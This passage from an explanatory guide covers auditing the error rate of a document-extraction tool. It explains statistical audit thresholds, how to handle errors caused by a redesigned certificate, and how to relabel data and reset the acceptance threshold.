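Suppose the office has promised an accepted error rate of at most 2% and audits 300 values. Finding zero or one error supports the promise at 95% confidence. Finding eleven or more errors is strong evidence that the rate has risen above 2%, since a tool with an error rate of exactly 2% would produce that many in only about 4% of such audits.

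If the audit finds between two and ten errors, the result is inconclusive, and the office should check more values. It can combine several months of results if nothing has changed. For example, nine errors in 900 values support an error rate below about 1.7%. The office should not combine months from before and after a known change, because the earlier results would hide the new errors.

When the error rate is too high, the office should first sort the errors by form, field and source. If they come from one redesigned certificate, the tool can stop accepting values from that certificate and keep processing the rest. If the errors are widespread, the office can look for a higher threshold that meets the target on recently checked values. If no threshold does, as with VERDICT's values on the shareholder notices, the tool should send everything of that kind to people until the office fixes the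 score.

### Relabeling and resetting

To reset the threshold, the office collects recent documents of the changed kind and has people record the correct values. It then uses one group of these documents to retrain the score, a second to set the threshold, and a third to test the result.

Using the same fields for the first two steps can give a badly wrong threshold. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) reports that, in one test with a 10% error target, doing so produced an average error rate of 12.7% and missed the target in 95% of the random splits. Using separate documents for the two steps lowered the average to 10.5%, but half the splits still missed the target, so the office also needs the margin for chance.

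The 120 or so fields that repaired VERDICT's evidence scores are too few to certify a strict threshold. Even if the tool accepted all 120 and none was wrong, the office could conclude only that the error rate is below about 2.5%. To meet a 2% target with 90% confidence, as in the earlier calculation, it needs around 400 accepted values if 1% of them are wrong. The office can start by labeling 120 fields, check whether the score has recovered, and label more only if it has.

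When the tool starts accepting values again, the office should audit a larger share of them for the first few weeks and keep the previous settings in case it has to restore them. It also has to check the values that the tool accepted between the change and the alarm. For the redesigned fire-door certificate, that means finding every rating the tool took from the new layout and comparing it with the page, including ratings that someone has already copied into a door schedule.
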